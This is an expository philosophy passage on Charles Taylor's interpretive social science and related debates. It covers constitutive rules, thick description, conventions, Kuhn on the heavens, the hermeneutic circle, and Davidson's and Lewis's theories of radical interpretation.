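To explain how a meaning can be part of a practice, Taylor borrows a distinction that the American philosopher John Searle drew in *Speech Acts* (1969). *Regulative* rules govern behaviour that would exist without them. People could take each other's goods whether or not a commandment forbade it. Without *constitutive* rules, such as the rule for the queen's move in chess, people could still push pieces of wood around a board, but they could not play chess. Some rules of chess are not constitutive, such as the custom that a player who straightens a piece should say "j'adoube". People could still play chess without it.

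Most practices have no explicit rules. No rule states which remarks end a negotiation, for example, and an experienced negotiator might be unable to say. Taylor therefore extends Searle's idea from constitutive rules to constitutive *distinctions*. People can negotiate as long as they treat some behaviour as a new offer and other behaviour as breaking off, even if they have no words for the difference. Similarly, a community may distinguish public occasions from private ones by changing dialect or style, even if its language has no words for "public" and "private".

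The extension makes the idea less precise. A chess player can look up how the queen moves, but it takes judgment to decide which distinctions negotiation could lose and still be negotiation. Taylor counts good faith among its implicit norms, yet governments sometimes negotiate only to gain time, and we still say they are negotiating, though in bad faith. The practice seems to require that people know the difference between sincere and insincere bargaining and can hold insincerity against someone, but evidently not that everyone be sincere.

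Winch had argued something similar in *The Idea of a Social Science*, starting from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule. To follow a rule, a person must be able to make a mistake, and Winch held that others must be able in principle to discover it. He too used voting as an example, arguing that a man can vote Labour only in a country with certain political institutions, and only if he has some familiarity with them. Winch also contrasted social practices with natural events, as Taylor later did using the example of the heavens. There was thunder before anyone had the concept of thunder, but it makes no sense to suppose that people gave and obeyed commands before they had the concept of a command, since doing so is the main way of showing that one has it. Winch extended the idea of a rule to cover nearly all meaningful behaviour, whereas Taylor ties meaning less closely to rules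 by talking of distinctions.

Geertz applied this to fieldwork in "Thick Description" (1973), taking both the phrase and the example of the wink from Gilbert Ryle. Ryle described the twitch, the wink, the parody, and the parodist practising at home in front of a mirror. A *thin description* reports only that an eyelid contracts, which is the same in all four cases. A *thick description* reports what each boy is doing, so the observer must know that a contracted eyelid can count as a signal in this society.

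An incident from Geertz's field notes shows how much may depend on this. In the highlands of Morocco in 1912, Berber raiders robbed a Jewish trader called Cohen. He had a trade pact with another Berber group, and with its help he seized the raiders' flock and settled with them for 500 sheep. When he came back, the French authorities took him for a spy, confiscated the sheep and imprisoned him. Cohen and the Berbers understood the sheep as compensation he was owed, but the French did not recognise that practice and took the sheep as evidence of dealings with rebels.

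### Common meaning and consensus

Political scientists often discussed intersubjective meanings as "consensus", which Taylor considers a mistake. Consensus exists when people's opinions converge, and each of those opinions is one that a person could hold alone. Intersubjective meanings give people the terms in which they can state their opinions and see that they disagree, so people who share these meanings can still be in fierce conflict. Taylor suggests that the quarrels of the Reformation and the American Civil War were so bitter partly because each side understood the other completely.

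A person cannot have an intersubjective meaning alone. Taylor considers children in missionary schools who absorb the values of a foreign society. For them these values are abstract ideals, whereas people in the missionaries' own society live by them in their dealings with one another. Many young people in the West around 1970 were in nearly the opposite position. They rejected the bargaining society, but they had grown up in it and could hardly avoid taking part.

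Taylor distinguishes a further kind, *common meaning*, which concerns what matters to a group. Almost everyone in a society may be attracted to a certain kind of beauty, but this attraction isn't a common meaning if only a few market researchers know it is shared and it has no place in public life. By contrast, Taylor says that everyone in Quebec refers to the survival of a French-speaking people there as a common aspiration in public debate. A common meaning requires, in his phrase, that "this sharing be shared", but it doesn't require agreement. Americans have fought some of their worst political battles over freedom because it matters to all the groups involved and they understand it differently. When a common meaning fades, the practices connected with it may continue for a time, and people may keep bargaining after bargaining has come to seem empty to them.

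Taylor thought these distinctions would improve explanations in political science, and applied them to a theory of Seymour Lipset's. Lipset had explained the stability of modern democracies partly by their effectiveness and partly by citizens' belief that their institutions were appropriate. He traced that belief in part to how soon groups such as the working class had gained access to politics. Taylor proposed that the meaning of work had also helped to win workers over. Industrial work required long, monotonous effort from people used to a life of seasons and festivals, and he thought they could accept it only because earning a living had come to mean taking part in a great common enterprise of production.

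This history is plausible, but it supports Taylor's thesis less well than the example of voting does. He says that workers could not have kept up the discipline without this idea *or some other* that had the same effect. That makes the idea a cause of their willingness to work, and Lipset could accept such a cause as one more widely held belief. Without the distinction between a free and a forced choice, however, there would be no votes for anyone to be willing or unwilling to cast.

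### Two claims about language

Taylor says that the language of a practice is "essential to its being the kind of reality it is". In later work, especially *The Language Animal* (2016), he made this part of a general theory. He opposed it to the tradition of Hobbes, Locke and Condillac, in which language is a tool for naming things that people could have noticed without it. Taylor sided with Herder and Humboldt, who held that language makes new feelings, purposes and relationships possible. His 1971 essay had already treated shame and negotiation in this way. *Charles Taylor on Constitutive Theory of Language and Self-Interpreting Animals* treats this general theory as the basis of his interpretive method.

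The essay supports two claims that are easy to confuse. The strong claim is that a practice cannot exist without its language, and the weak claim is that nobody can adequately describe the practice without that language. The weak claim follows from the strong one, since a description that omits part of what makes something a vote is incomplete. But someone can accept the weak claim alone. Taylor's 1964 argument about the agent's own view of the situation supports it, whether or not the practice could have existed under some other understanding.

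Whether the strong claim is true and informative depends on what counts as language. If language means having a word for the practice, the claim is false by Taylor's own example of the community that separates public from private by dialect. If every difference in how people treat two cases counts as language, the claim is hard to deny but uninformative. Taylor needs a standard in between, which requires that people can use the distinction to correct and criticise each other. Honeybee scouts dance for the nest sites they have visited, and the swarm moves after enough of them have gathered at one site. Many individual contributions thus produce a single result by a kind of preponderance. Yet no bee can complain that another's dance was forced or should not have counted, so the swarm does not vote by Taylor's standard.

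Even on this reading, the strong claim does not cover everything social. An economy can go into recession even if none of its members has the concept of a recession. They do need to understand buying, hiring and lending, but the recession is the combined effect of these acts, not an act that anyone performs. Winch allowed for such cases when he discussed "liquidity preference", an economist's term that business people do not generally use. He held that economists may use it to explain business behaviour as long as they can connect it with concepts that business people do use. The strong claim is most convincing for acts, like voting or making an offer, that people can perform only if they and others understand them as such. The weak claim applies more widely, because anyone explaining a recession must at some point mention people who thought they were lending money.

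### Could individuals' attitudes be enough?

Many philosophers would accept most of this and still deny that meanings exist "out there" in practices. They think a practice consists of individuals with attitudes that fit together in the right way. David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) contains the best-known theory of this kind. One of his examples comes from his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone exchange used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both people rang back, they would get an engaged tone, and if both waited, neither would get through. Residents came to expect the original caller to ring back, which gave each of them a reason to do what the others expected.

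In Lewis's analysis, a regularity in a group's behaviour is a convention when everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform if the others do, although a different regularity would have worked as well. All this must also be *common knowledge*, which means roughly that each person knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. The definition mentions only individuals and their attitudes, and it would apply to animals or machines that had the same expectations and preferences. It also offers a way to explain how people can share not only an attitude but also the knowledge that they share it. In Quebec, the aspiration to survive as a French-speaking people is common knowledge, while the taste known only to market researchers is not.

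Searle, from whom Taylor had taken constitutive rules, later developed an individualist theory. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), he held that institutional facts depend on collective acceptance. A piece of paper is money because people collectively accept it as money. Searle denied that this acceptance is just a set of separate personal attitudes. When one cook pours while another stirs, each intends to do her part in *our* making the sauce, and he thought no combination of "I intend" could replace that "we intend". But he located the "we" attitude inside each cook's head, so his theory requires no group mind, and no meanings beyond those in individuals and what they do.

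Taylor tried to resist this in his later essay "Theories of Meaning". Two strangers are travelling together in great heat, and one says to the other, "Whew, it's hot". Each already knew it was hot and could see that the other knew. Taylor thought that the remark still puts the heat *between* them, as something they now attend to together, and that no amount of knowledge about each other's knowledge would have the same effect. Something does change when the traveller speaks, but Searle could describe the change as the start of a "we" attitude in each traveller's head, and the example does not rule this out.

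Taylor also gives no example of two societies whose members have all the same attitudes, expectations and conduct but whose practices differ. Without such an example, the individualist may well be right that practices depend entirely on individuals. Taylor's criticism of political science does not require the individualist to be wrong, because the surveys he attacked recorded separate opinions *about* politics, while Lewis and Searle appeal to interlocking attitudes that make political acts possible.

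The content of those attitudes also matters. A group could adopt the convention of acting on whichever proposal gets more raised arms, and an observer could describe that convention in terms of arms and numbers. But if the group members are voting, they will also expect one another to disregard an arm raised at gunpoint, and the observer would need the concepts of force and choice to describe that expectation. Similarly, a theorist might explain "accepting something as a vote" as giving people a right to have their choice counted, but "right" and "choice" belong to the same family of terms as "vote", much as "hiding" and "humiliating" belong to the same family as "shame". The individualist reply treats intersubjective meanings as attitudes of individuals, but we still need to understand those meanings, so the reply doesn't refute the weak claim. Searle, who thought institutions were impossible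 without language, accepted a version of the strong claim.

### Kuhn on the heavens

Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, rejected Taylor's contrast. He did not dispute what Taylor said about negotiation, but he denied that the heavens are any different. The two debated the matter at La Salle University at the end of the 1980s (Díaz 2013), and Kuhn's contribution later appeared as the opening chapter of the collection *The Interpretive Turn*.

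In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn had argued that scientists normally work within a *paradigm*, a body of concepts, standards and model solutions that they learn from their teachers. He applied this to Taylor's example. Greek astronomers classed the sun and moon as planets, along with Mars and Jupiter, but not the earth. According to Medeiros's *The Taylor-Kuhn Debate on the Distinction Between the Natural and Social Sciences* (2025), Kuhn concluded that communities with different paradigms do not see exactly the same things in the sky. Each community inherits its concepts as part of a culture, and an outsider has to recover them by the methods that historians and anthropologists use to understand foreign ways of thinking.

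Taylor had allowed that the natural sciences have the required data that don't depend on interpretation, but if Kuhn is right, they don't. The philosopher Hugh Lacey, whose comments Medeiros reports, adds that the terms Taylor regarded as independent of human beings are mostly terms for measured quantities, and that measurement depends on instruments and procedures scientists devise. These objections damage Taylor's picture of physics more than his account of society. They even weaken the old case against interpretive social science, because no one can fault anthropologists for lacking brute data if astronomers have none either.

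One difference remains between astronomy and the study of voting. Researchers in both fields have concepts, but voters also have their own, which help to make their actions votes. Kuhn could insist that we cannot say what stayed the same in the sky without using some astronomer's categories, but he would still have to grant that the moon needs no concept of an orbit to move in one. Taylor could therefore give up the claim that the heavens come to us free of interpretation and still hold that they do not interpret themselves.

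Kuhn did accept a difference between the natural and human sciences, but he located it in their everyday research. Understanding an unfamiliar paradigm takes interpretation, he said, but natural scientists working within one spend most of their time solving puzzles, not seeking new ways to interpret nature. Medeiros writes that Kuhn left open whether the human sciences differ in kind or are simply less mature. Kuhn suspected that parts of economics and psychology were already settling into puzzle-solving. Díaz finds him ambivalent and attributes this to a tension between his interpretive view of science and the explanatory project of his earlier book.

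Kuhn thought the best argument for a permanent difference was that social systems may change too quickly for any paradigm to hold. Taylor's account of self-interpretation gives one reason they might. The philosopher Ian Hacking described a related process, the *looping effect*, in which people respond to how others classify them and so change what the classification has to describe. If economists persuade wage negotiators that a certain tactic shows weakness, negotiators may stop using it, or start using it as a bluff, and the economists will have to describe the practice again.

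## How can an interpretation be shown to be right or wrong?

Two anthropologists may sit through the same village meeting and agree about every word spoken, yet one reports that the villagers were working towards unanimity and the other that they were bargaining. A recording won't settle their disagreement. If meanings help to make a practice what it is, a science of society needs some way to decide between such reports. Taylor's 1971 essay opens and closes with this problem, and he admits that his answer is scandalous by the usual standards of science.

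### The hermeneutic circle

Suppose the first anthropologist takes an elder's long silence as an invitation to the others to come round. She points out in support that a man who had objected then spoke again, more mildly. Her colleague hears the milder speech as a lower bid. She can cite another meeting, but he can read that one his way too. This is the *hermeneutic circle* again, in which, as Taylor says, only other readings can support a reading. The circle also connects parts and wholes, since we understand the meeting through the silence and the speeches, and each of these through our idea of the meeting. Mantzavinos writes in *Hermeneutics* that the German philologist Friedrich Ast was probably the first to draw attention to this, in 1808.

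The circle is not a fallacy, since neither anthropologist assumes the statement they want to prove. But their argument can succeed only if at some point they interpret something the same way. If they never do, one can try to awaken the other's sense of what is going on, or give up. Taylor adds that one person alone can face the same problem, since she may wonder whether her own intuitions are wrong.

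Taylor thought that perhaps the only sane response was to accept this uncertainty as our condition. Even calling it "uncertainty" compares it with a kind of certainty that nobody has. But many philosophers have wanted that certainty, and Taylor describes two ways they tried to get it.

Rationalists hoped for an understanding so clear that nobody who had it could doubt it. Taylor's example is Hegel, who thought that fully understanding the whole would show why it had to be as it is. Such an understanding would still be interpretation, but perfected, and Taylor says little more about the idea.

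Empiricists tried to get outside the circle by building knowledge from *brute data*, whose validity nobody can question by offering another interpretation. They once thought that sense impressions were brute data, and political scientists later looked for brute data too. If recording one such item requires no interpretation, neither does recording that two occur together, so a scientist could build up knowledge by recording which items occur together. The logical empiricists of the twentieth century added logic and mathematics, which they also thought beyond dispute.

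Brute data differ from what Elizabeth Anscombe and John Searle called "brute facts", which do not depend on any institution. The fact that a woman voted Liberal is not a brute fact in their sense, because it depends on the institution of elections. It can still be a brute datum, because the cross on her ballot paper leaves no room for dispute about how she voted. Taylor claims that we cannot describe the institution itself in brute data.

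He thought that computer models of intelligence expressed the empiricist hope more rigorously than earlier theories had. These models treat thinking as a series of operations that a program could carry out on input a machine can recognise. He cites *Computation* (1967) by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, who argued that a procedure no longer requires intuition or interpretation if a machine can carry it out. So if a psychologist's theory runs on a computer, it doesn't depend on anyone's insight to fill gaps in the procedure. This guarantee covers only the procedure. A program can count the raised arms in a film of a meeting and get the same total every time, but someone must still judge whether raising arms in this way counts as voting in that society.

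### Two readings of a riot

Taylor offers several standards in place of verification by brute data. An interpretation is better if it makes sense of more of what was puzzling, which it can do without making people look rational. For example, someone's contradictory actions may make sense once we see that his situation has contradictory meanings for him. A better interpretation should also explain why someone would hold its rival, while the rival cannot do the same in return. Finally, it may correct the participants. Taylor says the aim is to replace their "confused, incomplete, partly erroneous self-interpretation" with a correct one, based on what they do as well as what they say.

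He mentions that people might riot to get a hearing or to redress humiliation, but he doesn't develop the example. An imaginary riot shows what evidence could bear on each explanation. The police search young men every evening at a market in a poor district. One evening they break a man's arm, and three nights of rioting follow. An official at city hall thinks that the residents are bargaining. They want jobs and housing, nobody listens to them, and they are rioting to become harder to ignore. A sociologist thinks that they are responding to a humiliation.

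Both accept the same list of fires and arrests, but they should expect different things to happen next. If the residents are bargaining, someone should come forward with demands, and the fighting should ease when the mayor offers talks about jobs. If they are answering a humiliation, the offer may change little, but a public apology from the chief of police could end the fighting. Suppose the offer fails and the apology works. Suppose also that on the second night the crowd caught two policemen, stood them against the market wall, made them turn out their pockets, and let them go. The sociologist can explain this easily, because the crowd did to the police what the police did to them every evening, but it is hard to see how this would have strengthened anyone's bargaining position.

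The official might reply that the apology was the concession the rioters had been holding out for. He is then back in the hermeneutic circle, because whether an apology is a concession depends on how one reads everything else. But if whatever ends a riot counts as what the rioters were demanding, we can no longer learn anything from his reading about what they wanted.

The sociologist may also be able to explain his mistake. Officials at city hall spend their days dealing with groups that present demands and then settle. If the minutes of earlier meetings show that officials recorded complaints about the searches as requests for a youth club, she has evidence that they treat grievances as demands to bargain over. She needs this evidence because it is easy to explain away one's opponents, as a conspiracy theorist does when he says that his critics are dupes. Taylor concedes that the argument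 from better understanding can only carry weight with people who already occupy the better position.

Someone interpreting a riot may also have to correct the rioters' own accounts of why they took part. Suppose one rioter says afterwards that he only went out to steal shoes. If he left the shoes on the pavement and spent all three nights of the riot outside the police station, she has reason to doubt him. If he sold the shoes and never went near the police, she should believe him and accept that her interpretation doesn't cover everyone who was there.

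The official's reading would have made better sense of the riot if it had stopped within an hour of the mayor's offer, begun again when the talks broke down, and ended with an agreement on housing.

In his later work Taylor relied more openly on such comparisons. Choi explains that he came to ask whether moving from one account to another brings an "epistemic gain", rather than whether an account was correct by some neutral standard or superior to all others. He judged this gain partly by whether the new account can explain the old one. In "Explanation and Practical Reason" he imagines walking into a classroom and seeming to see a pink elephant, then rubbing his eyes and looking again more carefully. He trusts the second look because he knows he reached it by removing possible sources of error in the first, even though he has not compared either look with reality as it is apart from anyone's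 perception.

### Why Taylor gave up on prediction

At the end of the 1971 essay, Taylor rejects the logical empiricists' proposal that social scientists use insight to think of interpretations and then let successful predictions decide which are true. The riot might suggest this simpler rule, but Taylor gives three reasons why the human sciences cannot predict exactly, ordered from what he considers least to most important.

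Human affairs form an open system, since nobody can isolate a country's politics from its harvests, inventions and foreign wars. Taylor notes that meteorologists have the same difficulty. They still make useful forecasts, so this openness rules out certainty more than prediction.

Interpretive terms are also imprecise. Physicists can measure temperature as finely as their instruments allow, but no scale measures how resentful or how indignant a crowd is. The difference may matter a great deal, because money might calm a resentful crowd but insult an indignant one, and over the years those two responses could change a city in very different ways.

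Taylor's main reason is that people change the concepts by which they live. An astronomer can calculate where Mars will be next year because the same variables, such as position and velocity, describe the planet at both times. When people start to define themselves differently, their practices change, and we may need new terms to describe them. Anyone who could fully predict such a change would already have made it in their own thinking. For example, a medieval Catholic could not have predicted the Puritans in the way an astronomer predicts an eclipse, because he would have needed the general category of a stance towards the sacred, which Taylor thinks became available only after the Reformation and later secularisation.

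Taylor allows that people sometimes have premonitions, and he sees one in the legend of Faust, which writers retold several times at the beginning of the modern age. But they could express what they foresaw only in an old vocabulary, in which Faust sells his soul to the devil. Taylor concludes that human science looks backward and that a great change is much easier to understand afterwards than to predict.

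This is a good argument against exact forecasts of the distant future, but it doesn't support Taylor's broader conclusion that we cannot judge the human sciences by their capacity to predict. The mayor's offer and the chief's apology came within days of the riot, and everybody involved already had the concepts of an offer and an apology. The official's reading did badly because it led him to expect the wrong response. Nobody could use the sociologist's reading to predict what the district will care about in fifty years, but we should still test it by what it leads us to expect in the short term.

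### Is interpretation ordinary hypothesis testing?

The Norwegian philosopher Dagfinn Føllesdal argued in 1979 that interpreters need no special method, because they already use the *hypothetico-deductive method* of the natural sciences. Scientists often cannot check a hypothesis directly, so they add auxiliary assumptions, deduce what they should observe, and check whether they observe it. Folde (2016), in *Interpretation and the Hypothetico-Deductive Method*, stresses that the method concerns how people justify a hypothesis, not how they come to think of it. Føllesdal could therefore agree with Taylor that finding a good reading takes insight, but deny that insight has to settle whether the reading is true.

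One of Føllesdal's examples was Henrik Ibsen's play *Peer Gynt*, in which a strange passenger appears on Peer's ship in the last act. Critics have taken him for dread, death and the devil. Each hypothesis implies something about what he should say and do, which readers can check against the text. According to *The Hermeneutics of Postmodernity*, the literary theorist E. D. Hirsch similarly thought that devising hypotheses to decide between two readings was in principle no different from devising experiments.

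This describes the argument about the riot fairly well, and it corrects an exaggeration by Taylor. He wrote that when someone rejects a true theory in the human sciences, they have probably failed to grasp the meanings involved. But the official may not have heard about the policemen's pockets. The sociologist, though, could deduce that an apology would calm the crowd only by assuming that these residents would take it as restoring their standing. Elsewhere, a public apology from an enemy might be a fresh insult. Her auxiliary assumption is itself an interpretation, so the hypothetico-deductive method makes her reasoning easier to inspect but leaves her inside the hermeneutic circle.

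The German philosopher Wolfgang Stegmüller thought that natural scientists are in much the same position. He compared scholars' work on a medieval love song by Walther von der Vogelweide with astronomers' work on the quasar 3C 273, a very bright and distant object that looks like a star. In both cases, as Mantzavinos reports, people testing a hypothesis must first decide what counts as fact and what as background knowledge, and can do so only by reaching agreement through critical discussion. Taylor's possible reply to Kuhn also applies here, because quasars, unlike rioters, do not interpret themselves.

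The method also has a logical weakness. Let H be the hypothesis that the rioters are answering a humiliation, B the background assumptions, and E the success of the apology. If H and B together imply E, they still imply it when any further claim X is added, because adding a premise never removes a consequence. So the apology's success also seems to confirm "they are answering a humiliation *and* a foreign government paid them". Oliver Scholz calls this the relevance problem and proposes that interpreters accept whichever hypothesis best explains the evidence. Mantzavinos objects that nobody has found a generally accepted standard for the best explanation. He still defends the hypothetico-deductive method, but leaves the choice between hypotheses to critical discussion, with no mechanical procedure. His position is close to Taylor's view that the insight required in the human sciences is "unformalizable".

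Folde concludes that the method's defenders face a dilemma. They can safely claim that critics use it, among other methods, to justify the empirical hypotheses in their interpretations. But this claim is too weak to show that literary interpretation as a whole is scientific, which the original claim was meant to show. The method probably has more to offer a sociologist than a critic, because the people a sociologist studies, such as rioters, go on acting, and their later actions may refute her interpretation.

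The philosopher Michael Martin pressed a related objection. *Three Political Philosophers Debate Social Science* (Blakely, 2013) quotes his complaint that Taylor leaves "no objective way of validating interpretations of social phenomena". Martin thought that objective interpretations were possible. If he meant that people can weigh the evidence for two readings and find one better, the riot example supports him, and Taylor agrees in his later work. Taylor would deny only that the evidence must convince everyone, including people who don't understand what a humiliation is. Still, the circle alone doesn't establish Taylor's 1971 claim that further evidence cannot settle some disagreements. It shows that evidence in the human sciences always needs interpreting, but not how often people who keep gathering evidence will come to agree.

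### What if the participants are deceived?

Martin also thought that Taylor made the scope of social science too narrow, since a society may have features its members are unaware of. For example, riots might be more common in hot weather without any rioter knowing it. Daniel Little, another critic, feared that interpretive social science would describe people's views without explaining anything.

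Blakely replies with a distinction from Taylor's later essay "Understanding and Ethnocentricity". A social scientist needs the participants' own descriptions to identify what she wants to explain, but her explanation may use other terms. To count riots, a statistician must know enough about what the people in the street think they are doing to tell a riot from a carnival. She can then explain the number of riots by the temperature. This answers the charge that Taylor forbids such research, but a researcher who wants to find out whether the heat or the humiliation contributed more will still need the statistical methods of the social science Taylor criticised.

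Participants may also be mistaken in ways that benefit others. Suppose mill workers say their low wages are fair because the owner takes all the risks. A Marxist would call this *ideology*, a set of beliefs that hides people's real situation from them and helps keep others in power. If interpretation means seeing the mill as the workers see it, an interpreter seems bound to repeat the owner's justification for the low wages.

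Under Taylor's distinction, the interpreter has to start from the workers' idea of fairness, because without it she cannot understand why they don't strike, but she doesn't have to accept that the wages are fair. She might find that the owner has passed his losses on to the workers twice in ten years, that they learned the phrase about risk from him, and that they would call the same arrangement robbery if a neighbour proposed it. Her account would then correct theirs, partly by standards that they already use. It might also change the workers, since Taylor points out that people who adopt a clearer account of what they are doing will probably do it differently.

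Knowing what to do is harder when the interpreter is deceived. Taylor distinguishes simple error from *illusion*, an error that people's way of life keeps in place. His examples from around 1970 include defenders of the bargaining society, who could see only bargaining or madness in those who rebelled against it, and Western revolutionaries who imagined themselves in the position of Andean guerrillas. The official at city hall may share the defenders' illusion. If he agrees to meet only groups that bring demands, residents who want a meeting will bring demands, which will seem to confirm his belief that they only ever bargain.

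More facts may not correct such an illusion, because the official keeps finding facts at work that seem to confirm it. Taylor therefore thought that the right reply to "I don't understand" may sometimes be "change yourself", and he concluded that the human sciences cannot be free of values. His advice is plausible for the official, who might learn a lot from being searched at the market every evening. But it is also dangerous, because any sect leader can give the same advice. A convert, too, can explain both her old view and her new one, and will feel that she has gained by the change. Before trusting that feeling, she should ask whether her new view explains anything that people outside the sect can also observe and that her old view did not explain.

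## How did interpretation become an account of what belief is?

The official and the sociologist disagreed about what the rioters wanted, but both assumed that the rioters wanted something. Davidson, Lewis and Dennett, writing in the same years as Taylor, asked what makes it true that anyone wants or believes anything. They started from how we find out what other people think and arrived at claims about what thinking consists in. We learn what people believe by interpreting them, but it does not follow that to believe something is to be correctly interpretable as believing it. Astronomers learn about distant stars from their light, yet nobody concludes that being a star consists in sending light to astronomers. The inference about belief needs a further premise, and each of the three philosophers supplied a different one.

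### A speaker of an unknown language

In *Word and Object* (1960), the American philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who must translate a language that no outsider has learned. Davidson changed the task and called his version *radical interpretation*. His interpreter has to work out both what a speaker's sentences mean and what she believes, without help from a dictionary or a bilingual speaker. According to Davidson's *Belief and the Basis of Meaning* (1974), the interpreter's theory must cover every sentence of the language, and someone who doesn't understand the language must be able to verify it. The evidence therefore cannot include detailed facts about what the speaker believes and intends.

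Davidson allowed the interpreter to know which sentences the speaker *holds true*, when she holds them true, and what is going on around her. Holding a sentence true is already an attitude, so his evidence included more than bodily movements. But it is a single attitude that a speaker can take to any sentence, and an interpreter can often recognise it without knowing what the sentence means.

Suppose a linguist is staying with Ona, the last speaker of an unrecorded language. When Ona hears "sela bo", she nods on rainy days and shakes her head on dry ones. The linguist takes the nod for assent, a guess he may have to revise, and hypothesizes that "sela bo", when Ona says it at a given time, is true if and only if it is raining near her at that time.

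Ona's nod depends on what "sela bo" means and on what she believes about the weather. If the sentence meant that it was dry, and she was always wrong about the weather, she would nod on exactly the same days. The linguist can make any wrong meaning fit by crediting her with strange enough beliefs. He needs to know the belief to work out the meaning, and the meaning to work out the belief, so he has to work out both together.

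Davidson found a model for this in decision theory. A person's choice between two bets depends on how likely she thinks the outcomes are and on how much she wants them, but an observer sees only the choice. The British philosopher Frank Ramsey had shown in 1926 how to separate the two. Suppose she prefers outcome A to outcome B. One bet gives her A if a certain event happens and B if it doesn't, the other gives her B if it happens and A if it doesn't, and she has no preference between the bets. Let p be her degree of belief that the event will happen, and u(A) and u(B) the values she places on the outcomes. If she doesn't care about the event for its own sake, her indifference means that

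p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(B) = p·u(B) + (1 − p)·u(A),

which rearranges to (2p − 1)(u(A) − u(B)) = 0. Since she doesn't value A and B equally, p must be one half. The observer can then use this event to compare the values she places on other outcomes, and use those values to find her other degrees of belief.

Ramsey's method works only if Ona's choices are consistent. Davidson's interpreter has to assume more, namely that her beliefs mostly fit together and that she is mostly right about the ordinary things around her. This is the *principle of charity*, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides into a principle of coherence and a principle of correspondence. The linguist has no reason to connect "sela bo" with rain unless Ona usually notices when it rains.

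A charitable interpretation can still make Ona wrong. The linguist has found that she assents to "sela rin" when it snows and to "keth bo" when there is water in the jug, so he thinks "bo" means water and "sela" means something like falling. One evening Ona hears water on the roof and says "sela bo", but the sky is clear and a boy is spraying the house with a hose. She is right if the sentence means that water is falling, but mistaken if it means that it is raining. She then goes outside, sees the boy, and takes the sentence back while the water is still falling. Although the first reading credits her with one more truth, it makes better sense of her to suppose that she thought it was raining and found out that it wasn't.

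To reach this conclusion, the linguist had to consider what Ona would expect to hear when it rains and what she would attribute to a hose. Davidson held more generally that nobody can have just one belief. If someone seemed to think that rain was dry, was alive and rose out of the ground, we would have no reason to say that her beliefs were about rain at all. His *holism* is the view that what a belief is about depends on its place among many others, most of them true.

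Davidson concluded that rationality is *constitutive* of having a mind. In "Mental Events" (1970) he compared it with the rules for measuring length. If one stick is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, the first must be longer than the third. If someone's results regularly broke this rule, we would decide that he was not measuring length, rather than that the rule was false. Similarly, someone can believe a contradiction or act against her better judgement, but if nothing she said or did fitted with the rest, we would no longer be describing beliefs. Malcolm's argument about the man and the ladder relied on the same idea, that no experiment could separate wanting something from a tendency to go and get it.

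Davidson's further premise is that meaning is public. People learn a language from what others say and do in a world they share, so their words mean nothing beyond what an interpreter could learn from all such evidence. An interpreter can find out what someone means only together with what she believes, so Davidson held that her beliefs, too, include nothing beyond what an interpreter could learn in this way. He called the method of interpretation "epistemology seen in the mirror of meaning", a line that Malpas uses as an epigraph in *Davidson's Holism*.

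The premise is more convincing for words than for beliefs. A word would be useless for talking if nobody could discover its meaning, but a belief may be useful to a person who never reveals it. Davidson could answer that the evidence includes everything the person would say and do in other circumstances. Even so, a critic can accept that we must interpret people charitably and still wonder whether that is a fact about belief or about us. Davidson's answer is the comparison with length, which works only if belief is as tightly connected to rationality as length is to its rules.

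### Everything physical about Karl

Davidson gives his interpreter a good deal at the outset, since the interpreter already knows that the speaker holds some sentences true. Lewis's *Radical Interpretation* (1974), the source of the example about Karl, begins further back. P, the physical facts, includes the state of every particle in Karl's body, his entire physical history, and what would have happened to him under other conditions. From P, Lewis wants to determine Karl's beliefs and desires as we would express them, the same attitudes as Karl would express them, and the meanings of Karl's sentences. (Karl appears to speak Pig Latin.)

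Lewis describes behaviour in strictly physical terms. He counts the path and force of Karl's finger movements as behaviour, but not Karl's signing a cheque, because that description already includes what Karl intends. Lewis proposes six principles that connect the physical facts with Karl's beliefs and desires and the meanings of his sentences.

Lewis's version of charity has us attribute to Karl the beliefs and desires he ought to have, by our standards, given the life he has had. Some single way of learning from experience should lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly his. If everyone who taught Karl told him that whales are fish, we should expect him to believe it. We and Karl should also share some basic values, but only approximately, since upbringing can change these too, and Lewis gives the example that Karl may have learned to like raw eel.

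The *rationalization principle* requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what his body does. If his arm goes up, they should make it a good thing for his arm to go up then. Lewis states this in terms of *expected utility*, the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and added up. No other action open to Karl should have had a higher expected utility. Many different combinations of beliefs and desires can meet this requirement. For example, a man who sees a one in ten chance of deciding a vote that matters 100 to him has the same expected gain as a man who is certain to decide a vote that matters 10. Charity helps to choose between these accounts, since P also determines what light and sound have reached Karl from the rest of the room.

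The remaining principles bring in language. If "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, Karl should want to avoid saying it unless there is a lion, should think there is one when he hears it, and should expect the same of the people he talks to. Lewis calls this truthfulness and bases it on his theory of convention. The meanings of Karl's sentences should also follow from a limited set of reasonably simple rules. What Karl is disposed to say should normally reveal what he believes, unless he has a reason for secrecy. His beliefs should also come out the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

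Lewis treated Davidson's problem as one part of his own and suspected that this part, taken alone, has no definite solution. He thought Davidson relied too heavily on words as the expression of belief and neglected both non-verbal behaviour and language as a social practice. For example, Ona's linguist could have learned something from whether she brought in the washing. Lewis preferred to work out Karl's attitudes from all his behaviour, treating speech as just one part of it, and only then to work out what his words mean.

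Karl can have beliefs without anyone interpreting him, and the "mighty knower" who interprets him in Lewis's paper is only a dramatic device. Lewis assumes that two physically identical Karls could not have different beliefs.

Lewis uses a claim about definition to get from how we find out what people believe to what belief is. The six principles summarise what everybody knows about people, such as that they tend to do what they think will get them what they want. These platitudes define "belief", "desire" and "meaning", so a set of states that fits them well enough *is* a set of beliefs, desires and meanings. Someone who agrees that Karl's states fit and still asks whether he really believes anything must be using "believe" in another sense. This links interpretation to belief more directly than Davidson's premise does, but it depends on having the right list of platitudes. If people also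 commonly take believers to be conscious, consciousness belongs on the list. Lewis admitted that he might have overlooked important principles.

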